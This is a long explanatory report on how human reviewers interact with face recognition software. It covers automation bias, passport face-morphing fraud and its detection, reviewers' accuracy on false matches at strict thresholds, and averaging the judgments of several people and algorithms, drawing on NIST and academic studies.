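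The software could also be set to give no verdict in uncertain cases and send only those to a person. The reviewer would then have fewer pairs to compare and no verdict to copy. This would not catch errors that the software makes with a high score, and the remaining cases would be among the hardest. Fysh and Bindemann's participants did worse on pairs labelled "unresolved" than on pairs with correct labels, presumably because they no longer had the software's help.

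### Judging the faces before seeing the result

If reviewers record their own decision before seeing the software's result, the result cannot influence that decision. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence from other fields that this order reduces over-reliance. In face matching, the first studies suggest that it changes how people rely on the software and how confident they are, but does not significantly change their overall accuracy.

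Average accuracy can stay the same if people accept fewer of the software's wrong results but also reject more of its correct ones. Someone who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. The participants studied by Mueller and colleagues gave their own rating first and then often overruled software that was always right. Losing some correct matches to catch more false ones may be worthwhile in a police search, where a false match can lead to an arrest, but it may not be at a passport gate, which is meant to process many travellers quickly and accurately.

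When reviewers judge first, the agency also has a record of what they thought before seeing the algorithm's result. It can then count how often they change a wrong answer to a right one, and a right answer to a wrong one. The agency can combine the reviewer's initial judgment with the algorithm's by a formula, instead of having the reviewer combine them. Carragher and Hancock favour research on this procedure, but say that reviewers would still need a way to report an obvious error by the software.

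Hiding the algorithm's result from reviewers is hard because they can often infer it from how a case reaches them. A police reviewer who sees a probe beside a single candidate knows that the software or a colleague selected that candidate, even if the screen shows no score. An officer who receives a traveller from an automated gate knows that the gate did not let him through. To make the comparison blind, an agency would have to mix in other pairs, such as pairs containing candidates the software had rejected, so that reviewers could not infer the software's result from being shown a pair. None of the experiments described here tested this.

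### Time pressure and trained staff

Participants in the studies by Howard and colleagues and by Carragher and Hancock could look at each pair for as long as they wanted, but border officers often have only seconds. Howard and colleagues expect the software's false matches to be harder to catch under such pressure, and the formula above suggests why. A hurried reviewer gathers less evidence from the faces and so has more reason to defer to the software. If haste reduced a reviewer's d′ from 1.70 to 1.00, even a reviewer who followed the formula exactly would correct only 2% of the 92.9% system's errors, instead of a quarter.

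The experiments in this section tested volunteers, mostly in tasks where mistakes had no consequences. Carragher and Hancock acknowledge that people who take part for a small payment may be less careful than staff who use such systems every day. Kokje and colleagues mention early evidence that incentives reduce over-reliance. The exact percentages should therefore not be applied to a border desk or a police unit.

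Trained staff may also be swayed by an algorithm's verdict. Passport officers who used face recognition software every day were no better than untrained people at choosing from its candidate lists. Their daily experience with accurate software could even make them more trusting, as the round of correct labels did for Fysh and Bindemann's participants. In an experiment by Dror and Charlton that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners also proved open to influence, changing 17% of their own earlier judgments after being told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The effect was stronger for difficult prints.

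Forensic facial examiners are better at matching faces than the volunteers, so they have better grounds for rejecting a wrong result from the software. Their laboratories can also give them time to reach a conclusion before they see that result. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners who understand how an algorithm works might also learn when to discount it, but no experiment in this section tested that. An agency that wants to rely on this ability should test it by giving examiners face pairs with the software's results, some of them known to be wrong, and comparing their answers with those of colleagues who judge the same pairs without the software.

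## Blended passport photographs that deceive both people and software

When software confuses two people who look alike, a skilled reviewer may notice differences between their photographs. The reviewer is much less likely to catch a morph, which is a photograph blended from the faces of two or more people, because it can resemble each of them closely enough to deceive both the reviewer and the software.

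### How two people share one passport

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) drew attention to blended passport photographs with a story about a wanted criminal who cannot travel on his own passport and asks a friend for help. *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes how such a fraud would work. An accomplice with no criminal record applies for a passport using a photograph that blends his face with the criminal's. The passport officer compares it with earlier pictures of the accomplice, finds it similar enough and approves the application. The accomplice then gives the passport to the criminal, who also resembles the photograph. Checking the watermarks and special inks does not expose the fraud, because the passport is genuine.

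The fraud depends on the applicant supplying the photograph. According to *Visualizing landmark-based face morphing traces on digital images* (2023), authorities in most countries accept application photographs that don't come from a trusted source. Many also accept paper prints. Printing and scanning a picture can hide traces of editing.

Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, official guidance from NIST, that making a morph takes little technical skill. Nobody knows how common morphs are, since an agency without detection software has no good way to count them. Ngan and Grother cite several known cases, including some in Slovenia, and say ordinary border and immigration checks uncovered them.

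### Why software accepts both people

A morph can score above the software's threshold with both of the people in it, even if they do not match each other. Carragher and Hancock's system, for example, uses a cosine score with a threshold of 0.40. If two strangers' vectors were at right angles, they would score 0 with each other. A morph whose vector lay exactly halfway between them would be 45 degrees from each and score 0.71 with both. This example is simplified, because real software won't place a morph exactly halfway.

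Raising the threshold would stop some morphs but also genuine travellers. Ngan and Grother say morphs tend to produce high but somewhat reduced scores, as do old photographs, poor images and faces changed by injury or surgery.

At a workshop in May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST showed that leading developers' face recognition algorithms miss far fewer true matches than they did seven years earlier but are hardly less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. She hopes that algorithms able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs.

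### How often people accept a morph

In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked 28 volunteers, most of them students, to play passport officers. In each of 49 trials, the volunteers compared a traveller's face with a passport photograph, without knowing that some of the photographs were blends. They accepted 68% of the photographs that blended the traveller equally with another person, compared with 91% of the genuine photographs and 8% of those that showed somebody else.

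In a second experiment, 42 new volunteers learned about morphs, saw examples and could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". They accepted only 21% of the equal blends as matches. Individuals spotted from 14% to 100% of these blends, and some people who made no mistakes with ordinary pairs were very poor at spotting morphs. People who were better at noticing when two ordinary photographs showed different people tended to spot more morphs, but the correlation was a modest 0.36 and each person judged only seven such pairs.

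Training looked even more effective in a 2018 follow-up, *Detecting morphed passport photos*, which Kramer and colleagues summarize. Participants picked out morphs from sets of ten faces. Average d′ rose from 0.96 to 2.32 in the group that received some tips, and from 0.56 to 2.69 in the group that also practised with feedback.

The pictures in both studies had flaws that made detection easier and that a careful fraudster would remove. Some blends had a faint outline of the second person's hair, and participants learned to look for it.

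### Better-made blends

Kramer and colleagues therefore repeated the training study with 80 people and morphs retouched to remove visible flaws. In the practice task, participants had to say which of two faces was the morph. They were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 89% in the earlier study. Neither the practice nor a new set of tips improved their performance. In another experiment, 40 people judged single photographs. Those who had seen the tips were right 57% of the time and the others 54%, a difference that was not significant.

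The researchers also tested whether people would accept these morphs in person. Forty-seven students approached 1,410 strangers on a university campus, and each stranger judged one passport-sized picture, which showed the student, a similar-looking person or a blend of the two. The strangers accepted 83% of the genuine pictures, 49% of the blends and 16% of the pictures of somebody else. When the researchers asked for any reason to refuse the picture as identification, only 15 of the 470 people who had seen a blend mentioned signs of digital editing.

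After reading the tips, 64% of the people shown a blended photograph called it a morph, but so did 36% of those shown a genuine one. An officer who acted on such suspicions would stop more than a third of honest travellers.

In 18 of the 19 pairs that the researchers could compare, strangers accepted these morphs more often for one person than for the other. They accepted the better-matched person 62% of the time on average, which implies about 36% for the other. This limits the fraud, because the morph has to pass for the accomplice at the passport application and for the criminal at the border. However, the researchers had to form most of their pairs from a small group of students, and a real criminal and accomplice might look more alike.

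### Border guards and document examiners

In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested 469 specialists who check identities for a living and 103 students. The specialists came from more than 40 countries and were mainly government employees. Each participant judged 400 pairs of pictures, each pairing a trusted photograph with one that might be a morph. In a second test, 410 specialists judged 180 single photographs.

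| Line of work | People in the first test | Correct with a trusted photograph | Correct with a single photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Identity experts at embassies, police and other offices | 53 | 63.1% | 57.2% |
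| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% | not tested |

These percentages are poor measures of skill, because most of the suspect photographs were morphs. By the study's count, 384 of the 400 pairs contained one, so anyone who answered "morph" every time would have scored 96%. In the second test, that answer would have scored 67%, higher than any group's average. The border guards' figures are also identical to those for a mixed group of other staff, which suggests a copying error.

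When participants had a trusted photograph for comparison, they missed 35% to 39% of the morphs, depending on how the researchers had prepared the pictures, and mistook about 37% of the genuine photographs for morphs. When they judged a single photograph on its own, they missed 32% to 39% of the morphs. They also wrongly flagged 45% of the genuine digital photographs and 60% of those that the researchers had printed and scanned. Godage and colleagues conclude that experts missed "close to 30%" of morphs, which is lower than every miss rate in their tables.

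These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 with a trusted photograph and 0.2 to 0.4 without one. Untrained people in the experiments by Kramer and colleagues scored similarly, with a d′ of 0.73 in the live test and 0.22 to 0.38 with single photographs. The pictures differed, so this comparison is rough, but it shows no useful advantage for most specialists. Face comparison experts did significantly better than the other specialists when they had a trusted photograph. The length of training in face comparison made no significant difference.

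Participants' scores rose from about 58% in the first hundred pairs to 69% in the last, which Godage and colleagues take as support for training with many examples. Participants may instead have learned to answer "morph" more often, since nearly every pair contained a morph and they could see their score after each hundred pairs. They may also have become familiar with the faces, since the same 48 people appeared repeatedly.

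Selecting staff may help more than training them, but nobody has shown this for morphs. A speaker at the May 2026 workshop proposed putting super-recognizers at the front of border checks, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Godage and colleagues included 23 super-recognizers in their study but left those participants' results for a later one.

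### Software that looks for morphs

Some detection programs examine a single photograph for traces of blending. Others compare the suspect photograph with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one from a border gate, and look for differences in identity.

Kramer and colleagues built a simple program of the first kind, which classified 68% of photographs correctly. It did better than their participants, but it had learned from 172 other pictures made in the same way. Such programs can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of morph, and a passport office can't know which software a fraudster will use. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs when they had learned from examples made with the same software, but well below 40% when the software was new to them. Both figures are for detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs.

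The best two-image detectors were more consistent and caught 72% to 90% of morphs across different morphing methods. In the study by Godage and colleagues, one such detector did far better than the human participants, missing no morphs and wrongly flagging 4% to 6% of genuine photographs. A second labelled every photograph a morph, so agencies cannot assume that a given two-image detector will work on their pictures.

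*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate. Detection has improved a great deal since then, but it is still not good enough to decide cases automatically. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading two-image detector that would catch about 72% of morphs at the same false alarm rate. She suggested that agencies could run detectors in the background and investigate flagged cases afterwards. NIST had also added morphs made by two newer AI methods to its tests, and single-image detectors still had trouble with unfamiliar kinds. The summary table on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, last updated in January 2026, uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%.

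Even a 1% false alarm rate creates a lot of work when morphs are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a passport office receives a million applications and 100 contain morphs. At that false alarm rate, a detector that catches 72% of morphs would flag 72 of them, along with about 10,000 genuine photographs. If reviewers then judged the flagged pictures by eye, about as accurately as the participants who had a trusted photograph, they would classify roughly 46 of the morphs and 3,700 of the genuine photographs as morphs. Only about 1% of the photographs they classified as morphs would be morphs.

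### Investigating a suspicious photograph

Ngan and Grother recommend that investigators search the photograph for odd textures around the eyes, nostrils and lips, and also look for information outside it. A passport office can compare the photograph with all the applicant's earlier ones and search its database for other people with similar faces. In a renewal, searching with a genuine photograph should return the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph may return two different people, each with a slightly lower score.

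At a border, officers can take a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller and check whether moles, scars and the shape of the ears match the passport photograph. Some passports also store fingerprints or iris images, which fraudsters have less opportunity to manipulate because officials often collect them in person. If a passport application still looks suspicious, the passport office can reject it, keep the photograph as evidence and ask the applicant to have a new one taken at a trusted site.

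These checks can reveal a morph even when the blend has no visible flaws. A reviewer who only compares the passport photograph with the traveller repeats what the software did, and the blend does look like the traveller, so their agreement is weak evidence that the passport belongs to the traveller.

### Taking the photograph at the passport office

Ngan and Grother say that keeping morphs out of identity documents is one of the most effective defenses. The most trusted method is live enrolment, in which an official or another trusted attendant takes the photograph in person. The live experiment by Kramer and colleagues suggests that if a criminal had to use a passport with an ordinary photograph of his accomplice, strangers' acceptance rate would fall from 49% with a morph to 16%. Reviewers would not need to become more skilled, and they would not wrongly suspect more honest travellers.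 Software would also be comparing the faces of two different people again.

Live enrolment can require long journeys, so Ngan and Grother suggest that trained staff or certified photographers could take the pictures at town halls and post offices and send them directly to the passport agency. Photo booths and secure phone apps are also possible but deserve less trust. A booth, for example, needs to detect an applicant holding up a tablet that shows a morph.

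Border officers would still have to deal with natural lookalikes, and Kramer and colleagues note that a fraudster could wear a realistic silicone mask. A country that introduces live enrolment can't correct the photographs in passports it has already issued, or in passports from countries that still accept applicants' own pictures. Ngan and Grother suggest that border gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use attended live enrolment, which would reduce false alarms and give officers more time to check other passports.

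## Reviewing the false matches of current algorithms

Live enrolment would keep morphs out of new passports, but face recognition software also confuses people who look alike. With good photographs, it now does so very rarely. The remaining false matches are also hard for people to spot, and reviewers miss a larger share of them when an agency sets a stricter threshold. A strict threshold still gives better protection, because it prevents far more false matches than reviewers miss.

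### Accuracy on good and poor photographs

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit. In its one-to-one test, it usually sets each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of one in a million, then measures the share of mated pairs the algorithm misses. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes the March 2026 results, which cover more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of mated pairs, so an agency doesn't need a leading algorithm to get a miss rate of about 1% on such photographs.

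One-to-many searches have also become accurate. A leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, the developer IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest one-to-many test. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* reports that the company's entry came first in a search of 12 million people and made more than 40% fewer errors with visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. Vendors choose which results to publicise, so their announcements are a poor guide to how a typical system performs.

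Algorithms may have little room left to improve on arrest photographs. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk at a NIST conference, Klare (2025) compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The newer algorithms were about as accurate as the older ones on arrest photographs, but made about a third fewer errors on visa and border photographs. Klare works for ROC, which develops face recognition software.

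All these figures depend on the photographs used. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates came mostly from excellent arrest photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST (2021) reports that algorithms miss more true matches as the time between the two photographs increases. NIST has a separate category for low-quality webcam pictures searched against arrest photographs, but even a webcam picture may show a face better than a security camera across a shop. In the low-resolution experiment by Merino and colleagues, the algorithm got most pairs wrong once the pupils were only five pixels apart. A police force that searches with blurred stills can't assume that its software misses only 1% of the people it is looking for.

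### Why better software can make review harder

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Clothier and colleagues, *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?*, as evidence that newer algorithms can make review harder.

The strangers that newer algorithms falsely match may look more alike for two reasons. An older algorithm might give two strangers a high score because the lighting or pose was similar, and a person could often see at once that the faces were different. If a newer algorithm is less easily misled by such similarities, the strangers it ranks highest should resemble each other more. Agencies can also set a newer algorithm to a stricter threshold without missing many true matches, so only very similar strangers score above it.

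Total mistakes can fall even when reviewers face harder comparisons. If a new algorithm produces a tenth as many false matches and reviewers accept twice as large a share of them, a fifth as many will be accepted overall. An agency that measured only its reviewers' accuracy would see it decline after the upgrade, even though the system as a whole was accepting fewer false matches.

### Testing people on false matches from four commercial algorithms

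In the same preprint, Edakoth and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold. They started with about 2,300 good photographs of about 2,100 people, who faced the camera with a neutral expression in even light. Four commercial algorithms compared the photographs, and each missed at most 1% of mated pairs at every threshold in the study.

For each algorithm, the researchers found the thresholds that gave FMRs of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds divided the highest-scoring non-mated pairs into three bands. A pair in the loosest band would count as a match at an FMR of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000, and a pair in the strictest band would count as a match at one in 100,000 but not at one in a million. The researchers excluded twins and, with one exception, took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

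The reviewers were 801 untrained volunteers, each of whom judged 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet. Nine pairs were non-mated, three from each band. The other three were mated pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted the midpoint, "not sure", as "different". They had no time limit, but most volunteers finished within ten minutes. Nobody told them what the algorithm had decided.

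| FMR band | False matches the reviewers accepted | False matches the reviewers caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 to one in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| One in 10,000 to one in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| One in 100,000 to one in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The figures for the middle band can be calculated from its published d′ and c. Most of the decline came between the middle and strictest bands. Untrained people had a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75 on the short forms of the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, which researchers built with an open-source algorithm and human judges. The loosest and middle bands were therefore about as hard as this laboratory test, and the strictest band was clearly harder.

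One sentence in the discussion exaggerates the decline with the claim that the reviewers' detection rate "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting. Detection fell from about 91% to 79%, while the share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to keep human review, because a reviewer who catches about four in five false matches is still useful.

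The simplest explanation for the lower c in the strictest band is that the volunteers' criterion stayed the same while the faces became more alike. Edakoth and colleagues interpret the lower c as a weaker leaning towards "different", but volunteers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band a pair came from, so they could hardly have adopted a separate criterion for each band. The researchers calculated d′ and c for all three bands from the same answers to the mated pairs, so only the share of accepted non-mated pairs could change either measure. A rise in that share lowers c by half as much as d′, and here c fell by 0.28 and d′ by 0.57.

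Volunteers accepted only 67% of the mated pairs. Some of the rejections were "not sure" answers, which at work might lead a reviewer to ask a colleague. The volunteers may also have leaned towards "different" because three quarters of the pairs showed different people. These results cannot be used to compare people with software, because the researchers chose the pairs by their scores, which guaranteed that an algorithm set to an FMR of one in a million would judge all 12 of its pairs correctly.

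### Are some algorithms easier to check?

The four algorithms were similarly accurate, but reviewers did not catch their false matches equally well. These approximate percentages follow from the published d′ and c:

| Algorithm | Accepted, loosest band | Accepted, middle band | Accepted, strictest band | Mated pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% | 63% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% | 68% |
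| C | 11% | 11% | 29% | 69% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% | 68% |

In the strictest band, reviewers accepted significantly fewer false matches from A and D than from B and C. Reviewers of A's pairs also accepted slightly fewer true matches, so part of A's advantage may be because its reviewers were more cautious. In the middle band, the algorithms did not differ significantly.

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that algorithms may differ in how much they rely on the facial features that people use. If an algorithm and a reviewer both rely mainly on the eyes and brows, for example, both may mistake two strangers with similar eyes and brows for the same person. If the algorithm relies on other features, the reviewer has a better chance of noticing a difference. Whether people and software make different mistakes also affects how much an agency gains by averaging their judgments.

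But the evidence for ranking these algorithms is weak, because each one supplied only three pairs per band. One unusually close pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference. About 200 people reviewed each algorithm's pairs, so the study measured quite precisely how people respond to those particular pairs. The significance tests show only that other volunteers would probably respond similarly to the same pairs, not that reviewers would also do worse with the next three false matches from algorithm C.

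Edakoth and colleagues' recommendation is still sensible. They suggest that agencies choosing software consider how well reviewers catch each algorithm's errors, which the ISO/IEC 19795 standards for testing biometric systems do not cover. An agency could test this on its own photographs, with dozens of false matches from each product instead of three.

The agency should then multiply each product's FMR by the share of its false matches that reviewers accept. If two products have the same FMR and reviewers accept 16% of one product's false matches and 29% of the other's, the second lets through about 1.8 times as many. An agency could compensate by setting the second product's FMR a little more than half as high, as long as the product didn't then miss too many true matches. Reviewers' results should therefore decide between products only when they are otherwise close.

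### A stricter threshold compared with human review

Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings have the unintended effect of making reviewers less able to catch the remaining errors. Reviewers are indeed less likely to catch any given false match, but the warning doesn't take into account how many false matches there are.

Suppose an agency searches a database of 10,000 people 1,000 times, and everyone it looks for is in the database. That makes about ten million non-mated comparisons and 1,000 mated ones. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the software produces about 10,000 false matches: about 9,000 in the loosest band, 900 in the middle band, 90 in the strictest band and ten above it. At an FMR of one in 100,000, only the 100 in or above the strictest band remain.

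The table applies the measured acceptance rates to these numbers. Nobody has measured a rate for the ten pairs above the strictest band, so the table uses 21% for them. It also assumes the software finds 990 of the 1,000 true matches at every setting and reviewers accept 67% of those 990, or about 660.

| FMR | False matches by the software | Left after review | Share of matches that are wrong before review | Share that are wrong after review |
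|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 880 | 91% | 57% |
| One in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 115 | 50% | 15% |
| One in 100,000 | 100 | about 21 | 9% | 3% |

The strictest setting in the table leaves 100 false matches without review and about 21 with it. The loosest leaves about 880 even with review. Reviewing all 10,990 matches at the loosest setting removes about as many false matches as lowering the FMR tenfold, which takes no staff time.

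These figures are approximate because the researchers took the highest-scoring pairs from each band, and reviewers would probably catch more of a band's ordinary false matches. This matters most in the loosest band, which covers the widest range of scores among the pairs available to the researchers. But to do as well at the loosest setting as they do at the strictest, reviewers could accept only about 0.2% of the false matches, and untrained people have not come close to that in any test described so far.

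NIST's *FRTE Demographics* shows that error rates vary with age, sex and race. At a threshold that gives an FMR of one in 100,000 across a whole database, the FMR can therefore be higher within some groups, and people in those groups would then face more of the false matches.

### The true matches that reviewers reject

Reviewers also discard true matches. If they accept 67% of the 990 true matches in this example, they discard about 330 at every setting. They remove more than 9,000 false matches at an FMR of one in 1,000 but only 79 at one in 100,000, where they discard about four true matches for each false one they remove.

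The 67% is probably too low for ordinary work because it comes from the mated pairs with the lowest scores. On the full Glasgow test, which uses clear photographs taken in the same session, untrained people accepted 92% of mated pairs. At that rate, reviewers would discard about 80 true matches, roughly one for each false match they catch at the strictest setting. Photographs in real cases are often taken years apart, so the number of true matches discarded in practice probably lies between these two estimates.

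With photographs this good, the agency could do better by lowering the FMR to one in a million, where all four algorithms still missed no more than 1% of mated pairs. Without any review, that setting would produce about ten false matches, half as many as remain after review at one in 100,000, and would keep about 990 true matches instead of 660.

Human review is more valuable when most of the people sought are not in the database. If only 100 of the 1,000 are in it, an FMR of one in 100,000 gives 99 true matches and 100 false ones. Review would reduce these to about 66 true matches and 21 false ones, lowering the share of wrong matches from half to roughly a quarter. An agency that makes arrests from such matches may well accept losing 33 true matches to spare 79 innocent people. It could also send rejected matches to a forensic examiner instead of discarding them.

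### Larger databases and real searches

A threshold gives this protection only if the agency uses one. Slides by NIST's Grother distinguish a "lights out" search, in which the system accepts a result by itself, from an investigation, in which a person reviews candidates. In his example, the two best candidates have scores of 3.142 and 2.998. A reviewer sees only the first if the system applies a threshold of 3.0, but sees both, along with six people with much lower scores, if it returns the top eight. Many police searches return a fixed number of candidates in this way, so each reviewer has to reject several strangers however accurate the software is.

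In a large database, the closest strangers are also more alike than the pairs in the study. At an FMR of one in a million, a search as large as the one in the Robert Williams case would return about 49 strangers, all scoring higher than any false match the volunteers judged. The volunteers' database was too small to supply such pairs. Each algorithm made only about 2.2 million comparisons, of which about two would have scored above that threshold. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse with such lookalikes. They also expect accuracy to fall with candidate lists, where White and colleagues had already found high error rates in 2015.

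Unlike the participants tested by Carragher and Hancock, the volunteers also saw no decision from the software that could sway them, so 79% may overestimate how many false matches an untrained reviewer would catch on the job. However, the study included no forensic facial examiners, who would probably have caught more.

The study's averages also come from a small set of faces. Some pairs appeared in more than one version of the test, so the strictest band contained only nine different pairs of people, and there were only six different mated pairs. A new set of pairs could give a noticeably different acceptance rate, even with another 801 volunteers.

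Poor images remain the hardest problem. An agency can set a very high score threshold for clear photographs and lose few true matches, but the right person may score below that threshold in a blurred still. Investigators then have a reason to lower the threshold or to review a list of candidates without applying one. As a result, they depend most on human review for the images that people find hardest to match.

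## Combining the judgments of people and algorithms

When an agency cannot get a better photograph, it can have several people rate the same pair of faces. A computer can then average their ratings with one another or with the software's similarity score, which researchers call fusion. Fusion has improved accuracy more than most training courses have, but averaging in a weak reviewer's ratings can give a less accurate result than a good algorithm alone.

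### How averaging removes errors

Suppose two reviewers rate four pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person):

| Pair | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mated | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Mated | −2 | +3 | +0.5 |
| Non-mated | −3 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Non-mated | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Each reviewer misjudges one pair and has an AUC of 0.75. The averages are right for all four pairs and have an AUC of 1.0, because whenever one reviewer is wrong, the other is certain of the right answer. If both misjudged the same pair, the average would be wrong too.

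The method needs ratings because they show how sure each reviewer is. If these two had answered only "same" or "different", they would have disagreed about two pairs and had no way to settle them. When two people toss a coin after every disagreement, their expected accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies, so two equally good reviewers gain nothing.

Larger groups gain more, up to a limit set by the errors their members share. If n equally accurate people rate each pair, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the bell-curve model gives:

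d′ of the average = d′ of one person ÷ √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If reviewers have a d′ of 1.70, or an AUC of about 0.89, and r is 0.3, averaging two of them raises the AUC to 0.93 and averaging eight raises it to 0.97. Even an unlimited number would reach only 0.99, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes. A good morph is an extreme case, since it misleads both people and software.

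### Groups of people who never meet

White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, simulated group decisions using the answers of 300 people who had completed the full Glasgow Face Matching Test alone. They drew random groups and counted each group's majority vote. Groups of four were more accurate than individuals, and groups of 32 were right on 99.2% of pairs, compared with 89.9% for individuals. Combining answers also helped weak reviewers, as groups of eight or more drawn from the 47 people who had scored below 83% averaged 85.4%, compared with 82.1% for the best individual among them.

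Voting did not help groups of two. White and colleagues counted a split vote as "same" and report that these groups made more errors than individuals on both mated and non-mated pairs. That can't be right for the mated pairs, because under this rule a group rejected a pair only if both members did.

In their last study, the researchers collected ratings instead of votes. Sixty online volunteers rated the 40 pairs of the short Glasgow test on a seven-point scale. Half of them rated how similar the two pictures were, and the other half rated how likely the pictures were to show the same person.

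| People averaged | AUC, rating similarity | AUC, rating identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.809 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.843 | 0.941 |
| 8 | 0.892 | 0.971 |
| 29 | 0.917 | 0.985 |

One person's ratings of identity were more accurate than the average of two people's ratings of similarity. People can apparently tell that two pictures show the same person even when the lighting or camera makes the pictures look different, but rating similarity doesn't require them to use that knowledge. An agency that averages its reviewers' ratings should therefore ask them about identity.

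Most of the gain came from the first eight people. In an earlier study in the series, volunteers rated similarity, and accuracy levelled off at around ten people, well short of perfect. White and colleagues explain that this happens because people generally see some pairs of strangers as more alike than some pairs of photographs of the same person.

Averaging one reviewer's repeated judgments can also improve accuracy. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs three times in one session. People were right on 81.8% of pairs the first time and did not improve with practice, but the average of each person's three ratings was right on 84.0%. Averaging the ratings of three different people gave 88.5%. If three people of this ability made independent errors, a majority vote would be right on about 91%.

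One person's first and second ratings of the same pairs had an average correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for ratings by two different people, so a colleague's rating adds more new information than a second rating by the same person. Waiting a week between ratings did not significantly increase the benefit of rating twice. Someone who spends hours on one pair of photographs will probably remember their first answer, so repeated ratings seem better suited to routine checks than to forensic casework.

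Combining ratings helped most on pairs that about 70% of people judged correctly alone. There is little to correct on easy pairs, and the majority may be wrong on the hardest ones. An agency could save work by asking for more ratings only when the first reviewer is unsure, but it would then miss the first reviewer's confident errors.

### Discussion compared with averaging

Colleagues usually discuss a difficult case instead of averaging their ratings. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had students sit side by side at one screen, discuss each pair of faces and agree on an answer. Students who worked together were more accurate than those who worked alone. An experimenter's presence did not help students who worked alone, so the benefit probably did not come from trying harder in front of someone else.

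A pair of people could do better than its average member simply by following the better partner. To check this, Dowsett and Burton first tested each person alone. On face pairs from the Glasgow test, the better partners averaged 90.6% alone and the two partners together averaged 93.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On harder pictures of male models, the better partners averaged 80.6% alone and the two together 86.7%, which was a significant difference. The true benefit over the better partner may be larger, because the researchers identified that partner from only 20 or 30 pairs of faces, and a high score on so few partly reflects luck. But practice may explain some of the improvement on the harder pictures.

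Discussion and averaging seem to help about equally. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reports that two studies, including one by Jeckeln and colleagues (2018), found comparable gains from both. An agency can therefore choose between them on other grounds. Averaging leaves a record of what each person thought, works when reviewers are in different places and can include an algorithm. It also prevents one person from giving in to another. Dowsett and Burton mention classic experiments in which people publicly agreed with a group's answer that they privately thought was wrong, but note that face matching may differ.

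However, a reviewer who only submits a rating learns nothing from their colleague. In *The pairs training effect in unfamiliar face matching*, Ritchie, Flack and colleagues (2022) replicated Dowsett and Burton's finding that the weaker member of a pair later does better alone, and found that the improvement persisted after a delay. An office could get the benefits of both independent ratings and discussion by having reviewers record their ratings first and then discuss the cases on which they disagree.

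### Teams for candidate lists

In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon and colleagues compared the benefits of teamwork and selection. They simulated the Australian passport check, and 114 students did the task twice, a week apart. Each session had 80 applicants, with four candidates for each applicant. The students rated each candidate separately, on a scale from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match", before they reviewed the list as a whole.

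Selection helped less than the researchers had expected. Students whose average score on the first week's face tests was at least one standard deviation above the mean were right on 77.9% of the second week's lists, compared with 70.5% for all students. Most of the gain came from fewer false acceptances, at 13.1% for the selected students compared with 20.8% for all students.

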